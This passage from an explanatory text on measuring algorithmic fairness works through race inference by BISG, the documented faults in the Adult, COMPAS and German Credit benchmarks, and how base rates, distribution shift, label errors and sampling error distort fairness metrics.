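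The effect of the disparate-impact change on the supply of data is harder to predict. Some lenders avoided collecting data because a statistical gap could be used against them in court, and that risk is now lower under federal credit law. But the same risk was their main legal reason to test for gaps. Lenders still cannot legally ask most applicants about race, so the change seems more likely to reduce testing than to produce new data.

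### Estimating disparities without recorded attributes

The main workaround is to infer each person's group from other information. US financial firms do this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), following the CFPB's earlier practice. The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

probability of a race, given surname and address = (share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of that race's population who live in that area) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

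Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the applicant has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

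The estimated gap depends on how the lender uses these probabilities. The obvious method is to put each applicant in their most likely group and compare approval rates. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, describe earlier arguments that this tends to exaggerate disparities. The lender can instead count each applicant partly in each group, so that someone with a 67% chance of being Black counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. This reduces the exaggeration if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 67% of the people with that score are Black.

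An example with two neighbourhoods shows where the errors come from. East has 80 Black and 20 white applicants, and a lender approves 40 of them. West has 20 Black and 80 white applicants, and the lender approves 70. Suppose surnames give no information, so everyone in East has an 80% chance of being Black and everyone in West has a 20% chance. Assigning people to their most likely group counts all of East as Black and all of West as white, which gives an approval gap of 30 points. Weighting by probability gives approval rates of 46% for Black applicants and 64% for white applicants, a gap of 18 points.

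| What happens within each neighbourhood | True gap | Estimate from most likely group | Estimate from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white applicants have equal approval rates | 18 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| The lender approves 28 Black and 12 white applicants in East, 10 Black and 60 white in West | 34 points | 30 points | 18 points |

In the first case, sorting exaggerates the gap because it counts Black applicants in West, who do relatively well, as white, and white applicants in East, who do relatively badly, as Black. In the second case, the lender favours white applicants over their Black neighbours, and both methods underestimate the gap. Neither method can detect this favouritism, because the lender's records show only total approvals, which are 40 in East and 70 in West in both cases. The weighted method misses nearly half of the gap even though its probabilities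 are perfectly calibrated. It works well when the disparity follows address, but badly when the lender treats people with the same address differently because of their race.

These totals therefore support only a range of estimates, from a gap of 70 points in favour of white applicants to one of 10 points in favour of Black applicants. Fabris and colleagues cite other researchers' proof that nobody can reliably estimate the demographic parity difference when the available information is only weakly related to the group or to the decision. They also cite findings that some fairness interventions make a model less fair when the demographic data contain errors.

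Their own approach, quantification, estimates what share of a set of people belongs to a group without needing to classify each person correctly. The lender would estimate group B's share of approved applicants and of refused applicants, then calculate the approval rates from those shares. In the original loan example, group B makes up 50 of the 110 people approved and 50 of the 90 refused, which gives the group's correct approval rate of 50%.

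A simple form of quantification corrects for a classifier's known error rates:

estimated share = (share the classifier labels as group B − its false positive rate) / (its true positive rate − its false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier recognizes 80% of group B and wrongly labels 20% of group A as group B. Among the 110 approved applicants, it would label 52 as group B, or 47%. The formula gives (0.47 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or about 45%, which matches the true share of 50 in 110 even though the classifier mislabels one person in five.

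Fabris and colleagues tested six quantification methods under five kinds of difficulty, including changes in the population, and report that these methods estimated demographic parity better than earlier ones. Two gave precise estimates for groups but guessed individuals' attributes poorly, which makes them less open to misuse. But the correction needs reliable error rates, and a lender can learn these only from another dataset that records the attribute for similar people. Quantification therefore reduces the amount of demographic data a lender needs but doesn't eliminate the need for it.

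### The dispute over collecting more

Some resistance to collecting protected attributes is well founded. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded residents' religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews, although officials had designed the registers for other purposes. A company that records ethnicity or sexual orientation to test for bias creates a similar list, which hackers could steal, a later owner could use for advertising, or a government could demand.

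One reply is that refusing to record a protected attribute does not prevent discrimination, since a model can infer it from other features. Someone who wants to target a group can also infer it from names and addresses, so the lack of records may hinder auditors more than it hinders people with bad intentions. This reply is weaker for religion or sexual orientation in places where names and addresses reveal little about them. Recording these attributes there would expose people whom nobody could otherwise identify with confidence.

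Technical safeguards address part of the risk. Fabris and colleagues mention proposals that people give their attributes to a trusted third party or share them in encrypted form. This would limit what the company can see, but people would still have to trust whoever runs the system. Andrus and colleagues report that when a social media team asked its users whether they would share more demographic information to improve search results, the consensus was no. One objection was "then what are you not showing me?" Healthcare organizations had less difficulty collecting such data because they often need it for treatment.

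Better security can't solve the problem of categories. A form with fixed options forces people into groups they may not recognize, and the same box can mean different things. At one company, "unknown" gender covered both users who had declined to answer and users who had never provided a gender. Defenders of collection can answer that imperfect categories still reveal large disparities, and that people should describe themselves. But self-description is not always the right measure. If users of a service treat someone badly because they think she is Black, the relevant measure is the race they perceive, and recording that would require a person or program to guess everyone's race.

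Critics also question whether fairness methods reduce discrimination enough to justify collecting such sensitive data. The answer depends largely on what an organization does with the results. Some healthcare practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that they used disparities in their models to find problems anywhere in a patient's treatment, including ones the software had not caused. In less regulated industries, companies were afraid to find disparities they had no plan to fix. Collection is much easier to justify for the healthcare providers, because their patients may benefit in return for the risk.

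Even where there are strong reasons to collect data on protected attributes, the reasons to publish them are less clear. Keeping records from outsiders and deleting them after use are among the best protections against surveillance, but they also prevent other researchers from checking the results. An independent body could hold the records and run outside researchers' tests without releasing any individual's data, but it would need funding, and companies would need a reason to take part.

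## What re-examination found in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Anyone can download Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, so outside researchers have been able to check them, which they can't do with a bank's private files. They found serious faults in all three. Some are easy to correct, but others will remain as long as people use the data.

### Adult and its income cut-off

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from US census data and donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets for testing algorithms. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person, including their age, education, job, sex and race. The task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, which Fabris and colleagues call contrived and of little social use. Census data don't record decisions by banks or employers, so a gap between groups in a model's predictions is not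 evidence that any institution treated people unfairly.

Adult's documentation gave its source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several Census Bureau products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) identified the source as a 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey. They compared Adult's columns one at a time with the supplement's more than 400 candidate variables. They accepted a variable only if every row in Adult had an exact counterpart in the survey on that variable and all those already matched. Thirteen of the 15 columns met this test. Country of birth matched for nearly every row, and the researchers left out the remaining column, a statistical weight. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and, unlike Adult, gives each person's income in dollars.

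The median income in 1994 was $26,000. 76% of people earned less than $50,000, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women, so a program that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about that often for each group. Logistic regression, a simple standard model, is right 85% of the time overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Its higher accuracy for these two groups, which models often serve worst, comes mostly from how few of them earned over $50,000. Compared with always predicting a low income, the model gains 9 percentage points overall and less than 4 for either Black people or women.

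Ding and colleagues then varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. At each step they trained a model of many small decision trees and measured the gaps between men and women in positive predictions and in true positive rates. Both gaps and the model's accuracy changed substantially with the cut-off. They also tried one pre-processing, one in-processing and one post-processing intervention.

Removing either gap reduced accuracy much more at a cut-off near $25,000 than at one near $50,000, probably because an intervention has fewer predictions to change when few people of either sex count as high earners. The trade-off between metrics also changed with the cut-off. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had a positive outcome that the true positive rates were too uncertain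 to compare the methods meaningfully.

Ding and colleagues conclude that in many cases the $50,000 cut-off "understates and misrepresents the broader picture". The published claim most at risk is that a method achieves parity with little loss of accuracy, because a researcher who has tested this only on Adult has used a cut-off where the loss is relatively small. The simpler claim that a method reduces a gap is safer, although the size of the reduction still depends on the cut-off.

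Adult also has smaller faults. Fabris and colleagues report that about 7% of rows have missing values, that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, and that the race column uses an outdated "Asian Pacific Islander" category. But few machine learning datasets have such a good source. Trained interviewers collected the answers from people who had agreed to give them, and the Census Bureau designed the original sample to represent the US population.

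### COMPAS and the 998 extra defendants

Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. To test it, ProPublica obtained the scores of people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records on the county clerk's website, then added jail and state prison records. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe defended COMPAS with different measures, based on how often the scores turned out to be right.

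Most researchers use a file that ProPublica prepared for studying reoffending within two years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an error in the file by plotting defendants' screening dates.

The criminal records in ProPublica's COMPAS data stop at the beginning of April 2016, so only people screened by April 1, 2014 have a full two years of records. The file should contain only those people, but ProPublica applied this limit only to people who had not reoffended. It kept anyone who reoffended within two years, whatever their screening date. For example, of two people screened in August 2014, ProPublica would keep one who was arrested again that December and drop one who was not rearrested, because the second person's records covered only about 20 months.

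Barenstein counted 998 people with screening dates after the limit, all of whom had reoffended. Removing them reduces the file from 7,214 people to 6,216, the number who reoffended within two years from 3,251 to 2,253, and the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | Black defendants, original file | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original file | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
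| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Medium or high scores that proved right | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rate does not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the error added none of them. The share of recidivists with a low score barely changes, because the 998 recidivists the error added had medium or high scores about as often as the others (62% against 63%). ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

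Correcting the data does change the measures that Northpointe preferred. The share of people with a medium or high score who did not reoffend rises from 39% in the original file to 48% in the corrected one. The gap in predictive parity between Black and white defendants grows from about 4 points to about 6. Northpointe did not notice the error and used the same faulty data in its reply to ProPublica, as did academics and a court official in a separate reply.

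Barenstein thinks the mistake may have limited practical importance, and that Northpointe probably did not make a similar one when it developed the score. The mistake affects researchers more directly if they train their own models on the file, because a model that reproduces the file's recidivism rate will overestimate defendants' risk by about 9 percentage points on average.

### Arrest as a proxy label

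Even with the dates corrected, the outcome column records new arrests rather than new offences. The usual concern is that police arrest Black people more readily. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests told her little about a Black man except that he had been living in the city. If so, the bias affects both the outcome and the criminal histories that models use as features.

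Racial bias in arrest data does not always run in the same direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) studied violent crimes and found that the chance of arrest varied widely by place and type of offence. For assault and robbery, it was generally higher for white offenders. One explanation the paper considers is that police put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. In its statistical models, the direction of the link between race and arrest depended on which crimes the models included. Researchers therefore can't repair the COMPAS labels by assuming that police over-arrest one group by a fixed amount.

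Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 40 who commit a new offence, and police arrest 30 of the 40 in group A but only 20 in group B. A perfect model of offending would flag exactly the 40 offenders in each group. A researcher who checks it against arrests would count 10 false positives among the 70 people without an arrest in group A (14%) and 20 among 80 in group B (25%). The model would look biased against group B despite making no mistakes.

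Conversely, a model that predicted arrests perfectly would have an equalized odds difference of zero on the dataset, but it would identify 75% of the real offenders in group A and 50% in group B. A fairness intervention that closes a gap in error rates measured against arrests can therefore open one measured against actual offending, and researchers could not detect the new gap from the dataset.

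### Missing detention data and the wrong time period

COMPAS also has the selective labels problem, since the lack of a new arrest is informative only for people who were free. ProPublica subtracted time in jail and prison when it calculated how long it had followed each person. But Fabris and colleagues note that the dataset does not clearly show whether each defendant was released or detained before trial. This makes it hard for someone proposing a fairer score to estimate what would have happened if judges had used it.

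The outcome also fits the court's decision poorly. According to Bao and colleagues, US courts accept few reasons for detention before trial, including preventing violent crime and stopping defendants from fleeing. ProPublica's general two-year file also includes non-violent offences and arrests made after the original case had closed, when the defendant was no longer awaiting trial.

Some of the unfairness that researchers report on COMPAS may come from their own models. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) combined the predictions of many models trained on the dataset and found gaps in false positive rates of 1.8 to 3 percentage points, much smaller than other papers often report. Error rates for each group varied widely between the individual models, so a paper that trains only a few and picks one can find a large gap partly by chance. ProPublica's 21-point gap describes Northpointe's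 own score, so this result does not contradict it.

### The argument against COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao and colleagues, who include criminal justice researchers, argue that researchers should not use COMPAS as a general test of fairness methods. Scoring a method on a benchmark requires reliable outcomes, but the outcomes, criminal histories and race categories in COMPAS all contain errors. Many of these errors are probably linked to race, and there is no accurate record to check them against.

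Bao and colleagues add that a fairer score would not necessarily lead to fairer decisions, because judges can often ignore the score and each jurisdiction decides what to recommend at each level of risk. They cite research in which the predicted chance of re-arrest for people labelled "high-risk" ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. An intervention that changes the score slightly may affect decisions less than where a county sets its cutoffs.

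Researchers who ignore the setting can also mistake which outcome is desirable. While reviewing papers for leading conferences, one member of the group several times saw authors treat a high-risk prediction as the result a defendant would want, just because the dataset codes it as "positive". Equal opportunity would then mean giving recidivists in each group the same chance of a high-risk label, which does not benefit them.

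Bao and colleagues think publishing habits keep the dataset in use. Reviewers may reject a paper that leaves out an established benchmark. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment in response to reviews, so they choose data that are free and ready to download. Bao and colleagues would like reviewers to encourage well-designed simulations instead. They accept some research on criminal justice data, but want computer scientists to work with people who know how courts and police produce the records.

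Fabris and colleagues also note that the public COMPAS data contain obvious identifiers alongside race and criminal history, so anyone can easily identify the defendants.

### German Credit and the missing sex column

German Credit describes 1,000 loans made by a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The task is to predict whether the borrower kept to the contract, a question banks really ask. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, explains that the sample heavily over-represents bad loans, which make up 300 of the 1,000. The labels are also selective, because the data include only people who received loans.

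The extra bad loans distort some metrics more than others. Suppose a model correctly flags 70% of bad loans and wrongly flags 20% of good ones. In German Credit, it would flag 210 bad loans and 140 good ones, so 60% of its warnings would be right. At a bank where 50 loans in 1,000 go bad, the same model would flag 35 bad loans and 190 good ones, and 16% of its warnings would be right. The error rates are the same in both cases, but a predictive parity figure from German Credit would not apply to the bank that made the loans.

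German Credit's most serious fault for fairness research is that researchers cannot recover the borrowers' sex from it. The dataset combines sex and marital status in one column. In the original documentation, a copy of which is on a University of Iowa website, each code applies to only one sex. Code 2, for example, means a woman who is divorced, separated or married. Grömping showed in a 2019 report that the documentation is wrong. Code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single, and the column does not distinguish between them.

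Of the 22 papers using German Credit that Simson and colleagues examined, 10 reported extracting sex or gender from the data, even though it doesn't reliably separate women from men. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits the column for sex and marital status into women and men, and reports that 35.2% of women and 27.7% of men were bad customers. But the "women" in that comparison include single men, so the real gap could be larger, smaller or reversed.

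The mistake affects some claims more than others. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) developed statistical tests of whether a credit model treats two groups equally, and tried them on German Credit as if it contained 310 women and 690 men. Most of their models that left out gender as a feature passed, but some highly non-linear ones failed. The tests would work for any two groups, and they also applied their method to a second, much larger credit dataset. Their paper is still useful for its method, but its results on German Credit can't show whether the models treated women fairly.

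Software also spreads the error. The R package fairml, described in R Documentation's *German Credit Data*, includes a version of the dataset with a ready-made gender column, so someone who downloads it has no reason to look up the original codes.

The old documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. Fabris and colleagues note that this does not affect numerical results. However, a researcher who finds a gap between the two groups would name the wrong one as disadvantaged.

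Even if the sex column were correct, the dataset would be too small to compare men and women precisely. With groups of 310 and 690, the 7.5-point gap in the rate of bad loans has a margin of error of about 6 points. If a researcher sets aside 300 of the 1,000 loans for testing, the margin for those 300 is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap. The dataset records each borrower's age in years, so researchers can still use it to study age, although with the same limits on precision.

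### Whether to retire the old benchmarks

Defenders of these datasets can accept most of the criticisms and still argue that the faults matter little for comparing methods, because the data are real, the groups have different base rates and everyone tests on the same records.

The errors in German Credit and COMPAS weaken the argument about base rates less than one might expect. The sex column in German Credit is false, but there is still a gap between the groups it defines for an intervention to close. The follow-up error in COMPAS barely changes the gap in recorded reoffending between Black and white defendants, which is about 12 percentage points in the original file and 13 in the corrected one. But closing such a gap supports only a narrow technical claim about two sets of rows, and describing it as reducing discrimination against women or Black defendants would be misleading.

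If a benchmark needs nothing more than this, simulated data might work better, because the researcher would know the true outcomes. But real records are harder to tailor to a method, and they contain patterns nobody would have thought to include. This is a good argument for using Adult, where the outcome is a reported income, but a weaker one for COMPAS, because some of the patterns a method learns there may reflect how police make arrests.

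Researchers process the same dataset differently, which makes their results less comparable. Simson and colleagues counted eight ways of handling race in COMPAS. Researchers who remove the 998 extra defendants get different base rates from those who keep them.

COMPAS can still be used to compare methods, if done carefully. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) improves on a method that an earlier paper had presented on COMPAS. It accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues, but still runs its experiment on COMPAS so that readers can compare the results with the original. It describes this as a technical comparison only and warns that the dataset has no reliable ground truth. That is a sensible reason to use COMPAS, but it applies only when there is an earlier COMPAS result to compare against.

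Researchers could also repair the datasets. They can choose a different income cut-off with the reconstructed version of Adult, remove the late screening dates from COMPAS, and use the corrected codes for German Credit. But each repair makes new results harder to compare with old ones, and comparability was a main reason for keeping the datasets. Corrections also spread slowly. The corrected German Credit came out in November 2019, but Fabris and colleagues list several papers from 2020 and 2021 that still use sex as a protected attribute. No repair can recover the borrowers' sex or the offences that never led to an arrest.

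Adult is the easiest of the three to retire because Folktables, created by Ding and colleagues, offers newer census data with a similar task. COMPAS and German Credit are harder to replace because comparable court and bank records are rarely public. Researchers who stop using them may have to use simulated data or a dataset unrelated to courts or credit. Either may be adequate for a paper that only introduces a new method. For a paper that makes claims about bail or lending, it is better to obtain records from the court or bank concerned, even if this takes months and the records can't be made public.

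## Why the same metric gives different values in different populations

A researcher who tests the same model on records from the court or bank concerned may get quite different fairness figures from the published ones. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because most fairness metrics depend on base rates, which vary from place to place.

### Base rates and the impossibility results

Chouldechova's proof that equal error rates conflict with predictive parity rests on a single equation. Consider a group with base rate p. True positives make up p × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Predictive parity compares the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct:

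PPV = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Rearranging this gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose the PPV and the true positive rate are both 0.6 in each group, so that the last two factors multiply to 0.4. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 3/7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. The designer can close this gap only by letting the PPV or the true positive rate differ between the groups.

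In ProPublica's original file, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and a true positive rate of 63% for both groups, roughly midway between the two groups' actual figures, the equation would give false positive rates of 42% and 26%. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce a gap of 16 points, compared with the 21 points that ProPublica found.

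Chouldechova still considers the gap potentially harmful. Suppose a court sentences defendants rated low-risk to 6 months and those rated high-risk to 18. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups differ by 12 months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a 21-point gap, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months longer than their white counterparts.

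*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. No such score can meet all three of the following conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Calibration within groups means that, for example, of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% have a positive outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people with a negative outcome.

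The reason takes only a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If people with a positive outcome have an average score of y in both groups, and people with a negative outcome have an average score of x, then each group's base rate must satisfy

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

For given x and y, only one p solves this equation, so the groups must have the same base rate. The exception is perfect prediction (x = 0 and y = 1), where every p works. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

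Equal base rates make the conditions compatible but don't guarantee them. A court could satisfy all three by giving every defendant the same score, but this wouldn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. The exception is slightly wider for yes-or-no predictions. A model that produces no false positives has a PPV of 100% in every group, so it can have equal error rates and predictive parity even if it misses many positives.

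### Moving the lender to another region

The lender in the earlier example has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups. Suppose it opens a branch in a region where only 10% of group B would repay, while group A and both rates stay the same. Of 100 applicants from group B, it approves 8 of the 10 who would repay and 27 of the 90 who would not.

| | Original region | New region |
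|---|---|---|
| Group B's base rate | 40% | 10% |
| Group B's approval rate | 50% | 35% |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Group B's PPV | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0 | 0 |

The same model now falls well short of the four-fifths threshold. It would miss that threshold wherever group B's base rate is below 36%. An auditor who measured only the equalized odds difference would report no change, although more than three-quarters of the approved borrowers in group B would default.

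This example assumes that error rates stay constant, which is often untrue. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out when each gap carries over. Let S be the environment (here, the original or the new region), A the protected attribute, Y the outcome and V the model's inputs. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given":

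demographic parity gap carries over if V ⊥ S | A

equalized odds gap carries over if V ⊥ S | A, Y

Demographic parity keeps the same value in both regions if each group's applicants have the same mix of incomes and debts in both. The model uses only these inputs, so it approves the same share of each group in both regions, regardless of how many applicants go on to repay. Equalized odds keeps the same value if, within each group, the applicants who would repay have the same mix of incomes and debts in both regions, and so do those who would not. The lender's move meets the second condition but not the first.

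| What changes in the new region | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Carries over | Carries over |
| The share of a group who would repay, while repayers and non-repayers look the same as before | Can change | Carries over |
| Whether people with the same inputs repay, while the applicants look the same as before | Carries over | Can change |
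| How the lender records the inputs, for example through a different credit bureau | Can change | Can change |

A recession is an example of the third row. Suppose the same 100 people from group B apply, so the lender still approves 50, but half of those who would have repaid no longer can. Now 16 of the approved applicants and 4 of the refused ones would repay. The true positive rate is still 80%, but the false positive rate rises from 30% to 34/80, or 42.5%. The equalized odds difference rises from 0 to 0.125, while the demographic parity difference stays at 0.10.

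Several of these changes can happen together. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new medical device that produces different images and also reaches different patients. In the skin-condition data they tested, the patients, the diagnoses and the images all differed between the two settings.

To find out what has changed between two settings, researchers can draw a diagram of which variables cause which. For each variable, they weight the two datasets so that its causes match, then test whether the variable's own distribution still differs. The method needs some data from the new setting that includes protected attributes and outcomes, which researchers often lack.

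Without such data, a researcher may still be able to put an upper limit on the gap. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive upper bounds for a gap in a new population when the researcher knows only a limit on how far each group has shifted. One of their bounds is the old gap plus the product of the largest possible shift and the fastest rate at which the gap can grow.

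A group's approval rate at the lender is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, where p is the group's base rate. TPR − FPR is 0.5, so if the error rates stay constant, each one-point change in the base rate moves the approval rate by half a point. If neither group's base rate has moved by more than 10 points, the demographic parity difference can have grown by at most 10 points, from 0.10 to 0.20. This limit is not guaranteed if the base rates have moved further or the error rates have changed.

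### Accuracy and total unfairness

The impossibility results establish that some unfairness must remain, but they don't give its size. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* does so for scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group A's share of people with a positive outcome − group A's share of people with a negative outcome)

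Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums that give more weight to outcomes or scores that are common and include many people from both groups. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The proof splits the covariance between outcome and group twice. The first split, by score, isolates the miscalibration. The second splits what remains by outcome and isolates the imbalance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the rest simplifies to the product on the right.

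The identity also covers yes-or-no decisions if everyone with the same decision gets the same score. In the lender's original region, 80 of the 110 approved applicants would repay, so each approved applicant gets a score of 73%, and each refused applicant gets 22%. The mean squared error is 0.187. Group A makes up 60% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would not, so the budget is 0.187 × 0.20 = 0.037. All of it is miscalibration, because the lender's error rates are equal across groups.

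When the scores are recalculated for the new region, the mean squared error falls slightly to 0.176. But group A now makes up 86% of those who would repay and 31% of those who would not, and the budget rises to 0.096. Total unfairness more than doubles even though the predictions are slightly more accurate. A model's fairness is therefore hard to compare across two populations without also comparing their base rates.

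Within a single population, a more accurate model has a smaller budget, which is the weighted total of the different kinds of unfairness. If an intervention reduces one kind of unfairness but also lowers accuracy, the total rises, so another kind must increase by more than the first fell, after weighting. In the paper's experiments on COMPAS, interventions that improved one metric tended to worsen another and increase the total.

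The total can be small even when there is unfairness, because the identity adds positive and negative gaps. Unfairness to group A among people who would repay can cancel out unfairness to group B among people who would not. The close link with accuracy holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. For a numerical outcome such as income, the paper constructs an imperfect score that is balanced and calibrated in both groups even though their average outcomes differ.

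### Errors in the recorded outcomes

The examples so far have had correctly recorded outcomes. As the discussion of COMPAS showed, unequal arrest rates can make a perfect prediction of offending look biased. But errors in recorded outcomes can distort a metric even when they are equally common in both groups.

Suppose a faulty payment system records one in four repayers as a defaulter, at random, in both groups. In group A, the recorded defaulters are the 40 real ones and 15 people who repaid, and the lender approved 24 of these 55, or 44%. In group B, it approved 26 of 70, or 37%. The measured false positive rates differ by about 6.5 points, although the true rates are equal. If the fault affects only group B, the measured rates are 30% in group A and 37% in group B, so group B has the higher rate instead.

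*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if recorded labels are wrong equally often in each group, a model with equal error rates across groups on those labels also has equal true positive rates on the true labels. But the proof assumes that once the recorded label is known, the prediction adds no information about the true one. That assumption fails for the lender, because among applicants with a recorded default, those who were approved are more likely to have repaid than those who were refused.

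*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows that the measured gap between groups can be misleading. Segmentation models outline objects in images, and the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the outlines used as labels. On face photographs, as the corruption increased from 50% to 75%, the measured gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. At the same level of corruption, enlarging the outlines made the measured gap too large, and shrinking them made it too small.

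Such experiments need correct labels for comparison, which no court has. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) instead calculates how much label error would overturn a result. It cites evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but that police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often.

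In a hypothetical scenario for COMPAS, the records include every Black defendant who reoffended but miss some white defendants who did. If 12% of all white defendants reoffended without being recorded, the two groups reoffend equally often. Equal base rates remove the mathematical conflict, so one might expect the gaps in error rates to disappear.

The gaps in COMPAS's error rates between Black and white defendants remain after allowing for unrecorded offences. Applying the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues to ProPublica's figures puts the true false positive rate for white defendants between 5% and 29%, depending on how COMPAS had scored the people whose offences went unrecorded. The rate for Black defendants is 45%. COMPAS would also miss at least 37% of white reoffenders, compared with about 28% of Black reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues find that in most such scenarios the gaps would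 be larger than the recorded ones. This weakens the argument that different base rates alone explain the COMPAS gaps, although it depends on an assumption about unrecorded crime that nobody can check.

### Sampling error

Two samples from the same population can also give different values by chance. Suppose a test set contains 25 people from a group with a positive outcome, and the true positive rate is 0.6. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

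1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) = 0.19

The measured rate could easily be from 41% to 79%. The margin of error for the gap between two such groups is 27 points. A researcher would need about 370 people with a positive outcome to reduce the margin for one group to 5 points.

Fixed cut-offs such as the four-fifths rule ignore group size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace them with a test of whether chance could explain the gap in approval rates. The test uses a standard formula for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. They also calculate the smallest disparity the test could detect. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals for the result to be statistically significant. If the model refuses 90%, a group with no approvals needs at least 35 members for the result to be significant.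 The test can't detect discrimination against a smaller group, however severe, so a non-significant result for that group is not evidence of fairness.

Comparing many groups creates a further problem, because the highest and lowest measured rates are partly due to chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing differences across groups, including the largest gap. In their simulations, all six overestimated the true differences.

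Suppose a model is 80% accurate for everyone, and a researcher tests it on 5,000 people. If the researcher splits them into five groups of 1,000, the largest gap in measured accuracy between any two groups will be about 3 points on average. With 100 groups of 50, it will be about 28 points, even though the true gap is zero in both cases. A researcher who compared the model's disparities by age and by language could therefore conclude that language matters more simply because there are more languages than age bands.

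For the variance across groups, Lum and colleagues derive the exact excess:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' results

The researcher can therefore estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Bootstrapping, a common way to get a margin of error by resampling the data, adds more random variation, so it needs a second correction. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true performance, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value, while intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time.

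Before correction, the true positive rates of a model trained on Adult differed clearly across both the five racial groups and the eight age groups compared. The corrected figures did not rule out equal rates. The correction also lets researchers keep small groups in the comparison. Even with a large sample, retraining a model can change the metric, as it did on COMPAS.

### Inframarginality

Even when the outcome data are correct and the sample is very large, a gap in error rates does not necessarily mean that anyone received unequal treatment.

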